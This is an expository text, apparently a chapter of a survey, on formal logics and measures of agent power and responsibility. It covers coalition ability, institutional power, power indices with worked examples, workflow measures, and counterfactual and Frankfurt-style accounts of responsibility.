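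Know-how can depend on time and memory. If the safe allows unlimited attempts, the thief knows how to open it eventually, by trying every number from 000 to 999. If the safe looks the same after each failure, this strategy requires memory, because a thief without it would keep entering the same number.

For a coalition, one must also decide whose knowledge counts. Suppose one thief knows the first digit and another knows the last two. They know how to open the safe if they can talk to each other, but not if one must enter the whole number without help. Even with complete knowledge of the situation, the two robots at the door may still jam if they have not agreed on who goes first. The usual definition of coalition power assumes such an agreement.

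Passwords and keys protect a system by keeping intruders from knowing how to get in. An intruder can still type the correct password but doesn't know which one it is, so passwords and keys would offer no protection in a model where agents have perfect information.

### Power that rules confer

Some outcomes exist only because of rules. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt give the examples of officials who can marry two people, validate a will, appoint somebody to a post or change a regulation. An appointment may give the person appointed further powers.

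In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account of institutional power based on the relation "counts as". An agent has the power to create a fact within an institution if some act by that agent counts there as creating it. For example, a registrar has the power to marry a couple because pronouncing them married counts in law as making them married.

The relation is relative to an institution, since a ceremony can create a marriage under a church's rules but not under state law. As in Chisholm's paradox, the ordinary "if *p* then *q*" is inadequate. It is true whenever *p* is false, so it would give anybody who never conducts a wedding the power to marry people.

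Suppose a city forbids its registrars to conduct weddings on Sundays, but the law recognises such weddings anyway. Practical ability, power and permission can then come apart:

| Who acts | Able to perform the ceremony | Has the power | Has permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| registrar on Monday | yes | yes | yes | a marriage |
| registrar on Sunday | yes | yes | no | a marriage and a violation |
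| actor in a play | yes | no | yes | no marriage |
| impostor at the town hall | yes | no | no | no marriage, but a violation |
| registrar snowed in on Monday | no | yes | yes | no ceremony |

The city could instead have removed the registrar's power on Sundays, which would have made the weddings void. The choice between forbidding an act and making it void determines who bears the risk. Say a marketplace wants to stop purchasing programs from signing contracts above €10,000. If it forbids such contracts, a seller who receives one can still enforce it, and the buyer has to answer for the violation. If it makes them void, the seller loses the deal and has to check the limit before every sale. Voiding an act resembles regimentation, except that it prevents only the legal result, and the agent can still perform the act.

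Institutional power becomes practical power when its holder can perform the recognised act. A game model can therefore include facts like *married* in its states and let the rules determine which actions make them true. Changing a rule then changes what coalitions can force, even if the physical actions stay the same.

Jones and colleagues object to models that skip this analysis. One example is a 2010 model by Oren, Luck and Miles, which lists the agents that can exercise each power. Any professor, for instance, can oblige a student to write a conference paper. But the model doesn't specify what exercising the power consists of. This matters in practice because a program that monitors the student's obligations could not determine whether a remark in the corridor had created one. Jones and colleagues accept that software needs simplified concepts, but they want designers to start from a full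 analysis so that the designers know what they have left out.

### Power over another agent

So far, power has meant the ability to do something. Power over another agent can be defined through dependence. Agent 1 depends on agent 2 for a goal if agent 1 cannot ensure the goal alone but the two can ensure it together. In ATL, this is written ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇*goal* ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩◇*goal*.

A delivery robot that has to reach the third floor depends on the program that runs the only lift. If the program needs nothing from the robot, it can set the terms for its help. If a different program ran a second lift, the robot would depend on both programs according to the formula, because it can't get upstairs alone but can with either one. But neither program would be indispensable, so neither could demand much. One should therefore also check whether the robot could reach its goal with other partners.

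An agent that others depend on can't always block them. The lift program can keep the robot downstairs for good. At the door, however, robot 1 depends on robot 2 to get through, but robot 2 has no strategy that keeps robot 1 out. Robot 2 also depends on robot 1, so neither has an advantage.

Rules create another kind of power, which lets one agent change what others are obliged to do. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld paired each legal power with a liability, meaning that if one person has the power, someone else can have their legal position changed by it. Whether such a power is worth using depends on how the other agents will react.

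*Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, by Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, gives an example involving a library. A student has borrowed a book and would like to keep it past its due date, but cares most about avoiding a fine. The library cannot fine anyone. The game has two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one in which the student doesn't. The library can introduce a rule that late borrowers owe a fine to a separate finance office. In the model, an agent that is owed something prefers to receive it, so the finance office now has a reason to collect. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the student returns the book on time, so no fine is ever paid. The library has gained influence over the student purely by creating an obligation between the student and the finance office. It would lose this influence if the finance office preferred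 to do something other than collect fines.

### Writing conferred powers as code

In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller describe eFLINT, a language for writing rules that a computer can execute. A rule for an institutional act specifies who performs it, under what conditions, and which facts it creates or ends. Under the rule for assisting at a wedding, for example, the actor is a priest or bishop, and the act creates the fact of a valid marriage and ends the fact that the couple is attempting to marry.

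Their main example is an auction. David, the auctioneer, puts a watch on display with a minimum price of 100. The program implements "counts as" by linking the physical action of raising a hand to the institutional act of placing a bid. The link works only if the person is a registered bidder and an object is on display. It runs in one direction, so placing a bid in some other way does not raise anybody's hand. Five hands go up, each bid is 20 higher than the last, and Bob's is the final one. When David ends the bidding, Bob acquires a duty to pay him 180. David thus has the power to impose a duty on Bob, but only on the terms set by the bids.

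The language keeps ability, permission and power apart by putting their conditions in different places:

| Where the condition stands | What it limits | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| on a physical action | ability | the agent cannot do it |
| on an institutional act | permission | the act is a violation but still takes effect |
| on an effect of the act | power | the act does not have that effect |

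The middle row covers the registrar who conducts a wedding on a Sunday, but a programmer can also produce this case by mistake. In the auction program, the requirement that an auctioneer start the bidding is a condition on the act. If Alice, who is only a bidder, starts the bidding on a clock, the program reports a violation but still puts the clock on display. To make Alice's act void, the programmer has to attach the condition to the effect, so that the clock goes on display only when the actor is the auctioneer. A legal text that reads "only the auctioneer may start the bidding" could be interpreted either way, so someone has to choose an interpretation before writing the code.

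Van Binsbergen and colleagues report that eleven software systems have used eFLINT, one of them in regular operation. They leave it to people with legal expertise to interpret the rules and decide which events fall under them. For example, once the program has recorded that Bob raised a hand to bid, it can work out what he owes, but it cannot determine whether he was actually waving to a friend.

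## Measuring how much power an agent has

An agent's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) shows this with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, where a proposal needs a majority. The first member has more than three times as many votes as the third, but any two members can pass a proposal and none can pass or block one alone. In the terms of the previous section, all three have full inability, yet each decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. A power index measures how often an agent's participation decides whether a coalition succeeds.

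### Counting coalitions and counting orders

A coalitional game assigns every coalition C a value v(C), which represents what its members can achieve together. In a simple game the value is 1 if the coalition wins and 0 if it loses. The empty coalition loses, all agents together win, and extra members never turn a winning coalition into a losing one. If a coalition loses without an agent and wins once the agent joins, the agent is pivotal for that coalition, and the case is called a swing.

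The two best-known indices count swings differently:

- An agent's Banzhaf score is the number of coalitions for which it is pivotal. Dividing the score by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of coalitions among the other agents, gives the Banzhaf measure. Dividing it by the total of all agents' scores gives the Banzhaf index.
- For the Shapley–Shubik index, agents join one at a time. An agent's index is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

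Each council member is pivotal for two coalitions and in two of the six orders, so both indices give each of them 1/3.

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the Shapley value, which also covers games where coalitions can have values other than 0 and 1. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the coalition's value v when it joins, averaged over all orders in which the agents can join. The agents' Shapley values always add up to the value of the full coalition, which is why the Shapley value is also used to divide responsibility.

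### Three agents and a resource

*Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009) applies the indices to partial compliance. A coalition wins if its members' compliance is enough to achieve the objective, whether or not the other agents comply. In the paper's example, three agents pass a resource to each other, and the distribution of power depends on the objective. The small model below reproduces two of the distributions. Agent 1 starts with the resource, and a dropped resource is lost for good.

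| Holder | Lawful move | Forbidden move |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | hand it to agent 2 | drop it |
| agent 2 | hand it back to agent 1 | hand it to agent 3 |
| agent 3 | hand it to agent 1 | drop it |

If the objective is that agent 3 never gets the resource, only agent 2 matters, because no other agent can give agent 3 the resource. Agent 2 is pivotal for all four coalitions of the other two agents, so it scores 1 on both indices and the others score 0.

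Now suppose the objective is that the resource is never lost. Agent 1 has to comply, since it could drop the resource immediately. At least one of agents 2 and 3 also has to comply, because otherwise agent 2 may hand the resource to agent 3, which may drop it. The winning coalitions are therefore {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}.

| Agent | Pivotal for | Banzhaf score | Pivotal in the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
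| 1 | {2}, {3}, {2,3} | 3 | 2-1-3, 3-1-2, 2-3-1, 3-2-1 |
| 2 | {1} | 1 | 1-2-3 |
| 3 | {1} | 1 | 1-3-2 |

The Banzhaf index is 3/5 for agent 1 and 1/5 for each of the others, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The indices differ because agents 2 and 3 can both arrive before agent 1 in two orders, so agent 1's swing for {2,3} counts twice in the Shapley–Shubik index and once in the Banzhaf index.

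The same method applies to the conference where agents *a*, *b* and either *c* or *d* had to return their equipment. The Banzhaf index is 3/8 each for *a* and *b* and 1/8 each for *c* and *d*. The Shapley–Shubik index is 5/12 each for *a* and *b* and 1/12 each for *c* and *d*.

Very different systems can produce the same game. *Scientia Potentia Est* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) gives an example with three agents. The first knows that a company's share price will rise if sales are up. The second knows that it will rise if the new chief executive has signed a contract. The third knows that sales are up and that the chief executive has signed. The third agent and either of the others can together work out that the price will rise, but the first two cannot do so without the third. A coalition wins if its members' combined knowledge is enough to reach that conclusion. One index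 is again 3/5 for the third agent and 1/5 for each of the others, and the other index is again 2/3 and 1/6.

The indices are less suitable when more compliance can defeat an objective. Under the tunnel law L, for example, it remains possible for the westbound train to go first unless the eastbound train complies. The eastbound train's compliance determines whether this objective is met, but the train's Banzhaf score is 0 because the score counts only changes from losing to winning.

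### Why the counting is hard

*Power in Normative Systems* proves that computing an agent's Banzhaf score, the number of coalitions for which the agent is pivotal, is #P-complete. The problem is in #P because two runs of a CTL model checker are enough to test whether an agent is pivotal for a given coalition. The number of coalitions grows exponentially, from eight with three agents to more than a billion with thirty.

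Computing an agent's score is hard because it can require counting the solutions of a propositional formula, which is the standard #P-complete problem. Suppose each agent has one forbidden move, which leads to a state that only this move can reach. The condition that the system never reaches that state holds exactly when the agent complies. Joining such conditions with "and", "or" and "not" gives an objective that matches any propositional formula, with an agent for each variable. If the objective also requires one further agent to comply, that agent is pivotal for exactly the coalitions that satisfy the formula, so its score is the formula's number of solutions.

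Counting the satisfying assignments of a propositional formula is #P-complete even if the formula contains no "not". The Banzhaf score is therefore hard to compute even for objectives built only from "on all paths" operators, although a single test shows whether a given coalition is sufficient for such an objective. Checking whether an agent is indispensable also takes only one test, which is whether all the other agents together fail without it.

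The score itself is easy to compute in some cases:

- If a norm is *k*-robust, an agent is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the others comply. All agents have the same score, which a binomial coefficient gives directly.
- If success requires all members of a fixed group of *m* agents and nobody else, each member is pivotal for 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ coalitions, and everyone else for none.
- If agents have voting weights that are small whole numbers, one can count all coalitions with the same total weight at once.

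The resource game belongs to the third group. It is equivalent to a weighted vote in which agent 1 has weight 2, agents 2 and 3 each have weight 1, and a coalition needs a total weight of at least 3 to win. Multiplying out (1 + x)(1 + x) for agents 2 and 3 gives 1 + 2x + x², so one coalition of these agents has weight 0, two have weight 1 and one has weight 2. Agent 1 is pivotal when the others' total is 1 or 2, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 swings.

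In other cases one can estimate the Banzhaf measure by testing random coalitions. With 10,000 of them, the standard error is at most 0.005, however many agents there are.

### Power in a workflow

In many organisations, power depends on who can carry out which steps of a procedure. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) models such procedures as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent steps. A transition can fire when the places leading into it hold enough tokens, and firing removes those tokens and adds new ones to the places that follow. Each transition has a list of agents that can fire it. A coalition wins if its members can complete the procedure by some route on their own.

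Besides the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, Marino and colleagues define two measures based on routes instead of coalitions. The usability index measures how much of the work an agent can do. Each step on a route is worth one point, shared equally among the agents able to perform it, and the index averages an agent's points over the routes. The gatekeeper index measures how much later work depends on an agent's steps. One step dominates another if every path to the second goes through the first. An agent gets credit for each step whose closest dominating step is one of its own, and shares that credit with the other agents able to perform the dominating step.

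They tried the measures on several small processes with agents a1, a2 and a3:

- Bottleneck: there are three steps in a row. Any agent can perform the first two, but only a1 can perform the last.
- Funnel: any agent can perform the first step, a1 or a2 the second, and only a1 the last.
- Skewed fork-join: the process splits into two branches and needs both. Any agent can start and finish it, a1 or a2 can handle one branch, and only a3 can handle the other.

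The table gives the values for a1, a2 and a3 in that order.

| Process | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Funnel | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Skewed fork-join | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The skewed fork-join has the same structure as the resource game, with a3 in the role of agent 1. Agent a3 is indispensable but also needs a1 or a2.

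The gatekeeper index does not capture the bottleneck, where only a1 can perform the last step, because no step comes after it. It also does not capture the unequal branches. A path can reach the final step through either branch, so neither dominates that step, even though the process needs both.

The coalition-based indices identify the indispensable agent each time but do not distinguish the bottleneck from the funnel. In both cases, a1 can complete the whole process alone, so the other agents never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The usability index distinguishes the two, but it depends heavily on a step's position in the route. The published figures match an average over every stage of a route, from the first step alone to the complete route, so earlier steps count more often. If a1 were the only agent able to perform the first step instead of the last, its usability would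 be 0.74 instead of 0.41, although the process would depend on a1 just as much.

Marino and colleagues also model an attack in table football, where passes can fail and a coalition's value is its probability of scoring a goal. With four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, the Shapley–Shubik formula gives each attacker 0.22 and each defender 0.05. Usability is higher for defenders (0.15) than for attackers (0.06), because every attack starts with the defenders. Marino and colleagues conclude that attackers are pivotal according to the coalition-based indices. But the number of players who share a role also matters. With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, each defender gets 0.17 and each attacker 0.12.

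As the number of players increased from 6 to 20, the time needed to compute the coalition-based indices grew exponentially, to tens of seconds, while the route-based measures stayed at around one second. However, the test did not increase the number of steps. The route-based measures are defined as averages over all possible orders of the steps, and ten parallel tasks can take place in more than 3.6 million orders.

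Power indices can also be equal in cases that differ in ways that matter for security. Suppose two agents can each delete a file alone. Each is pivotal only when the other does not take part, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. If deletion instead requires both agents, each is pivotal only when the other takes part, and the measure is again 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/2 in both cases.

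*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates the two cases. It considers coalitions that can bring about an outcome but could no longer do so if any member left. If the smallest such coalition containing an agent has *d* members, the agent scores 1/*d* for that outcome. Each agent therefore scores 1 if it can delete the file alone and 1/2 if it needs the other. But in the resource game all three agents score 1/2, since each belongs to a winning pair, so the measure does not show that agent 1 is indispensable.

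### When some coalitions are more likely than others

According to *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019), most indices measure how sensitive the outcome is on average to one agent's behaviour, and they differ in the probabilities they assume. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that an agent is pivotal if every other agent independently takes part with probability 1/2, which makes all coalitions equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that all orders of the agents are equally likely. Napel explains that the same index results if all agents take part with the same unknown probability *p*, where every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

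In the resource game, agent 1 is pivotal if agent 2 or agent 3 complies, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Averaging this over all values of *p* gives agent 1's Shapley–Shubik value, 2/3. Agent 2 is pivotal if agent 1 complies and agent 3 does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The same averaging gives agent 2 a value of 1/6.

If we know how likely each agent is to comply, we can use those probabilities directly in the calculation. The last three columns below give the probability that each agent is pivotal, assuming agents decide independently.

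| Compliance probabilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The ranking reverses in the last row, although agent 1 is still the only indispensable agent. Agents 2 and 3 rarely comply, so the objective usually fails whatever agent 1 does. A designer who can make one agent more reliable should choose agent 2 or 3. Raising agent 2's compliance from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability of success from 0.171 to 0.252, while raising agent 1's from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 0.19.

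A standard power index describes the position that the rules give an agent before anything is known about how the agents behave. It does not measure how often the agent's behaviour will matter, unless the probabilities it assumes match how the agents actually behave. The index is useful for comparing designs, but it can mislead a designer who has to decide which agent to monitor.

Real voters can behave very differently from the independent fair coins that indices of the Banzhaf type assume. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption on American and European election data. Under the assumption, the chance that one vote decides an election among *n* voters is about 0.8/√*n*, or 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. The paper found that the chance is roughly proportional to 1/*n* instead, because large elections are much less close than coin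 tosses would make them. For example, if the result has a standard deviation of five percentage points around an even split, the chance for a million voters is about 1 in 125,000. The paper limits its criticism to indices of the Banzhaf type and treats the Shapley–Shubik index separately, as a measure of how agents divide the spoils of winning.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects with blocks of votes bargained in supervised chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the subjects' power, whereas their shares of the votes did not. The experiment was designed to exclude political influences other than vote trading, so it supports the indices under conditions close to those they assume. This result is compatible with the election data, although the two seem to conflict.

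Artificial agents may not behave independently. If agents 2 and 3 in the resource game run the same program and always act alike, they are effectively one agent. The game then has two agents, both necessary, and agent 1's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) changes the probabilities that the indices assign to coalitions. Each coalition has a cohesion level, and its probability is proportional to that level raised to an exponent. The Shapley–Shubik version also multiplies this term by the usual weight for the coalition's size. The paper derives both versions from axioms, with computer-checked proofs.

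One of Pitz and Ferraz's examples is the West German parliament elected in 1980, where the conservative CDU/CSU had 226 seats, the social democratic SPD 218 and the liberal FDP 53. Any two parties had a majority, so the standard index is 1/3 for each. Pitz and Ferraz set a coalition's cohesion at 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the distance between its most distant members on a left–right scale. In 1982 the FDP moved towards the CDU/CSU and changed coalition partners.

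| Party | Standard index | Before the FDP moved | After the FDP moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.387 |
| SPD | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| FDP | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.394 |

The SPD lost power without losing a seat, which the standard index cannot show.

The method is less convincing when it excludes a party completely. In the German parliament elected in 2025, Pitz and Ferraz model the other parties' refusal to govern with the far-right AfD by giving every coalition that includes it a cohesion of 0. Before they account for any other ideological distance, the CDU/CSU gets 0.52 and the SPD 0.30, which they describe as the Shapley values of the reduced game. But removing the AfD and counting orders among the four remaining parties gives the CDU/CSU 0.58 and the SPD 0.25. The results differ because their formula keeps the size weights for five parties. It therefore understates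 the gain of the CDU/CSU, which every majority needs once the AfD is excluded.

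## Responsibility: who brought it about and who could have prevented it

A power index measures an agent's power before anything has happened. To determine which agents were responsible after something has gone wrong, formal models compare what each agent did with what it had the power to do instead.

### Cause, blame, liability and duty

Suppose a delivery robot turns a box on its side and breaks the vase inside, because a warehouse clerk had labelled the box "not fragile" without looking. Four parties could be called responsible, each in a different sense. The robot caused the damage. The clerk is to blame for it. The firm that owns the robot may be liable, meaning it has to pay. The warehouse manager was responsible for making sure labels are correct, a duty that existed before anything broke.

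Most formal definitions of responsibility concern causes. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) describe causal responsibility as necessary for both moral and legal responsibility. This is plausible for blame, but an employer may be legally liable for damage that only an employee caused. Causing damage is also not sufficient for blame, since the robot damaged the vase but is not to blame for it.

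### One outcome, two buttons

Two agents at a production line each have a button that stops the line. Both press at the same moment, and the line stops. The outcome is overdetermined, since either press alone would have been enough.

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define three kinds of causal responsibility for an outcome that has occurred:

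- Active responsibility: the agent's actions ensured the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable. The deliberative STIT operator expresses the same idea.
- Passive responsibility: the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had acted differently and everyone else had acted as they did.
- Contributive responsibility: the agent belonged to a coalition whose actions were enough to ensure the outcome, and the actions of the other members would not have been enough.

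Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter relative of passive responsibility. An agent has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The four definitions give different results even in very small cases:

| Case | Active | Passive | Counterfactual | Contributive |
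|---|---|---|---|---|
| one press is enough, both agents press | both | neither | neither | both |
| one press is enough, only agent 1 presses | agent 1 | agent 1 | neither | agent 1 |
| the line stops only if both press, and both do | neither | both | both | both |
| three people push a car off a cliff, two would be enough | nobody | nobody | nobody | all three |

In the first row, each agent ensured that the line stopped, so both are actively responsible. But neither could have kept the line running, because the other pressed too. Passive and counterfactual responsibility differ in the second row. Agent 2 did not press, so the line would have kept running if agent 1 had not pressed either. But agent 1 could not have guaranteed this, since agent 2 could have pressed.

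Some real institutions have the structure of the first row. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that either party can ensure the execution by refusing clemency, but neither can prevent it alone.

Contributive responsibility is a version of the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright named in 1985. In the car example, any two of the three people form a sufficient set, and both are necessary to it. Parker and colleagues took the idea from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees.

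They also prove that whenever an outcome was not inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of all the agents together ensured the outcome. If we remove the agents one at a time, at some point the remaining actions are no longer enough to ensure it, and the agent just removed is contributively responsible.

The definition can count many agents as responsible for the same outcome. If a committee of nine votes unanimously when five votes are enough, all nine members are contributively responsible. Determining how responsible each member is requires a numerical measure.

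An agent that acted too late to matter can also count as responsible. Suppose agent 1 presses at step 1 and stops the line, and agent 2 presses at step 2. Agent 2's plan would have stopped the line by step 2 whatever agent 1 did, so agent 2 is both actively and contributively responsible for the line stopping at some point. Describing the outcome more precisely solves the problem here, because only agent 1 is responsible for the line stopping at step 1.

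### The principle of alternative possibilities

Counterfactual responsibility is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out an argument for it, using a bank robber called Kristin:

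1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
3. So if she is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she could have refrained.

The first premise is widely accepted, though a few philosophers think people can be blameworthy without having done anything wrong. The second applies the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Even if both premises are true, the argument covers only blame. Someone who deserves praise did what they ought to have done, so the argument gives no reason to think they could have done anything else.

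Everyday judgements also support the principle. We excuse people who acted under hypnosis or severe compulsion. But these people often lack other capacities, such as the ability to think clearly about what they are doing, and this may be the real reason we excuse them.

The formal definition changes the principle in three ways. It applies to outcomes instead of actions. "Could have done otherwise" now means having a strategy that guarantees the outcome is prevented. And having such a strategy is sufficient for responsibility, whereas in the principle the ability to do otherwise is only necessary.

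The last step has odd results, as one of Jiang and Naumov's examples shows. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, so he is counterfactually responsible and the lorry driver is not, even though few people would blame the uncle for braking.

The result also depends on where the model starts. If it included the earlier moment when the lorry driver chose how closely to follow, the driver would have had a way to prevent the collision too. Philosophers use a similar approach, called tracing, for people who limit their own alternatives. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from hitting someone, but he could have stayed sober.

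### Frankfurt's counterexample

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it, writing in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that it "is false". Formal papers still often cite him for it. Jiang and Naumov call it "Frankfurt's definition" of responsibility, and Naumov and Tao call it "Frankfurt's principle". In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) also credit him with it, though they add that philosophers have argued for and against it.

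In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can control Jones's decisions, for instance by manipulating his brain. Black would rather not interfere, so he watches and will step in only if Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

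Frankfurt holds Jones responsible because Black's presence played no part in what Jones did or why. Under his replacement principle, people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This excuses someone who acts only because of a compulsion, but not Jones.

Defenders of the original principle have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Suppose Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If the twitch or its absence settles the decision, something determined it in advance, and many defenders will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided differently.

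Derk Pereboom replies to this dilemma with a case in which the warning sign never appears. Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device in his brain will make him claim the deduction if such a reason occurs to him. No such reason does, and he claims the deduction on his own. Nothing determined that the reason would not occur to him, but he could not have decided to be honest, because the device would have acted first. Critics have disputed this case too.

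Another defence is that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have failed to perform the action *on his own* and forced Black to step in. Frankfurt's allies answer that Black would then have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible.

A third defence is that Jones kept his general ability to decide otherwise, just as a driver without a car still knows how to drive. This might save a version of the principle, but it does not help the formal definition, which depends on what the agent could do in its actual situation.

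Engineers often build arrangements like these, which is a reason not to dismiss such cases as too bizarre to matter. A backup controller that acts only if the main controller fails to act has the same role as Black, as does a driving instructor with a second set of pedals.

### Who was responsible if it would have happened anyway?

The principle is more plausible for outcomes than for actions. Suppose Black would make Jones vote for the Republican if Jones decided not to, but Jones votes that way without interference. Jones seems responsible for voting that way. He is less clearly responsible for the Republican having one more vote, since this would have happened whatever he decided.

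William Rowe thinks that people can be responsible for inevitable outcomes. In his example, you are on a train heading for a safe stopping point. You throw a switch that sends the train down another track, where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, Peter was ready to throw the switch if you did not, so you could not have saved the dog. Rowe still holds you responsible for its death.

The formal definitions disagree about this case, partly because Peter can be modelled in several ways:

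| How the model treats Peter | Active | Passive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| an agent whose actual actions stay fixed | yes | yes | no |
| an agent whose strategy stays fixed | yes | no | no |
| an automatic device that is part of the track | no | no | no |

If Peter is an agent, he could have chosen to leave the switch alone, so the dog's death was not inevitable and your action ensured it. If he is a device, the death was inevitable, and nobody is responsible for it under any of the definitions.

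Passive responsibility depends on what "acted as they did" means. Peter did nothing, and if we hold that fixed, the dog would have lived without your action. But his strategy was to throw the switch if you did not, and if we hold that strategy fixed, the dog dies either way.

An observer usually sees what happened but not the strategies behind it, so De Giacomo and colleagues also define passive responsibility relative to a history. An agent is responsible in this sense if it would be passively responsible against at least one strategy consistent with both the history and the known rules of the environment. Peter did nothing, which is consistent with a strategy of never touching the switch, so you are responsible under this definition unless the rules imply that he would have thrown it.

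Frankfurt's case therefore casts doubt on the idea that only the agents that could have guaranteed prevention are morally responsible. It does not refute the definition of counterfactual responsibility, which correctly identifies those agents. In systems with backups, active responsibility is closer to Frankfurt's judgement than counterfactual responsibility is, provided that the model treats the backup as an agent with a choice.

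### Not knowing which move is right

Naumov and Tao show why responsibility requires knowledge, using a simple version of the straw draw that officials in Northumberland, England, held between candidates to settle a tied council election in 2017. Alice holds a short and a long straw so that Bob cannot tell which is which, and Bob picks one. The short straw loses. Suppose it is on the left. If Bob picks it, he is counterfactually responsible for losing, because picking the straw on the right would have guaranteed a win.

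This is unfair to Bob. The usual solution is to require that the agent also knew how to prevent the outcome, in the same sense as for the thief and the safe. Neither left nor right works for both positions of the straws, so Bob did not know how to prevent the outcome and is not responsible.

The knowledge condition does not necessarily excuse agents that choose to stay ignorant. If the rules let Bob look at the straws first, he knows a winning strategy, which is to look and then pick the long one. He is therefore responsible if he picks without looking and loses. This result holds only if the model includes looking as an action.

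Naumov and Tao found that checking the condition one step at a time can excuse too many agents. Suppose a robot without memory can get home through corridor X, where every turn leads back to a hall it recognises. Once inside, it cannot tell X from corridor Y, where some turns lead nowhere, and no single turn is safe in both. Under the step-by-step check, the robot therefore does not count as knowing how to get home through X. But from outside, it can tell the corridors apart and knows that any turn in X will work. Naumov and Tao add the rule that an agent does not need to know what to do at a point where every available action leads to success.

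Parker and colleagues treat knowledge differently. An agent is actively responsible in their "agentive" sense only if its plan guarantees the outcome from every starting state it considers possible. For passive and contributive responsibility, the agent only has to consider the outcome possible, and in their model it always does if the outcome occurs. A driver would thus be responsible even for a freak accident. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that the outcome was reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

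### Anticipating responsibility

An agent that wants to avoid responsibility has to consider it before acting, when it does not know what the others will do. Parker and colleagues say that an agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if there is some starting state it considers possible, and some behaviour by the others, for which its plan would make it responsible for that outcome.

In the two-button example, neither agent is passively responsible for stopping the line after both have pressed. But an agent that plans to press cannot rule out that the other will not, in which case its own press would determine whether the line stops. Both agents therefore anticipate passive responsibility.

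The same is true in general. If an agent is contributively responsible for an outcome, the agents outside its coalition could have acted in a way that made its own action decisive. So an agent that anticipates contributive responsibility also anticipates passive responsibility.

Parker and colleagues use this to show that agents can coordinate without communicating. Suppose two agents stand beside separate tables and both want the two tables lifted. Neither agent can ensure this alone. An agent that does nothing will be passively responsible for the failure if the other lifts its table, but an agent that lifts its own table will not be responsible, whatever the other does. If both agents avoid passive responsibility, they lift both tables.

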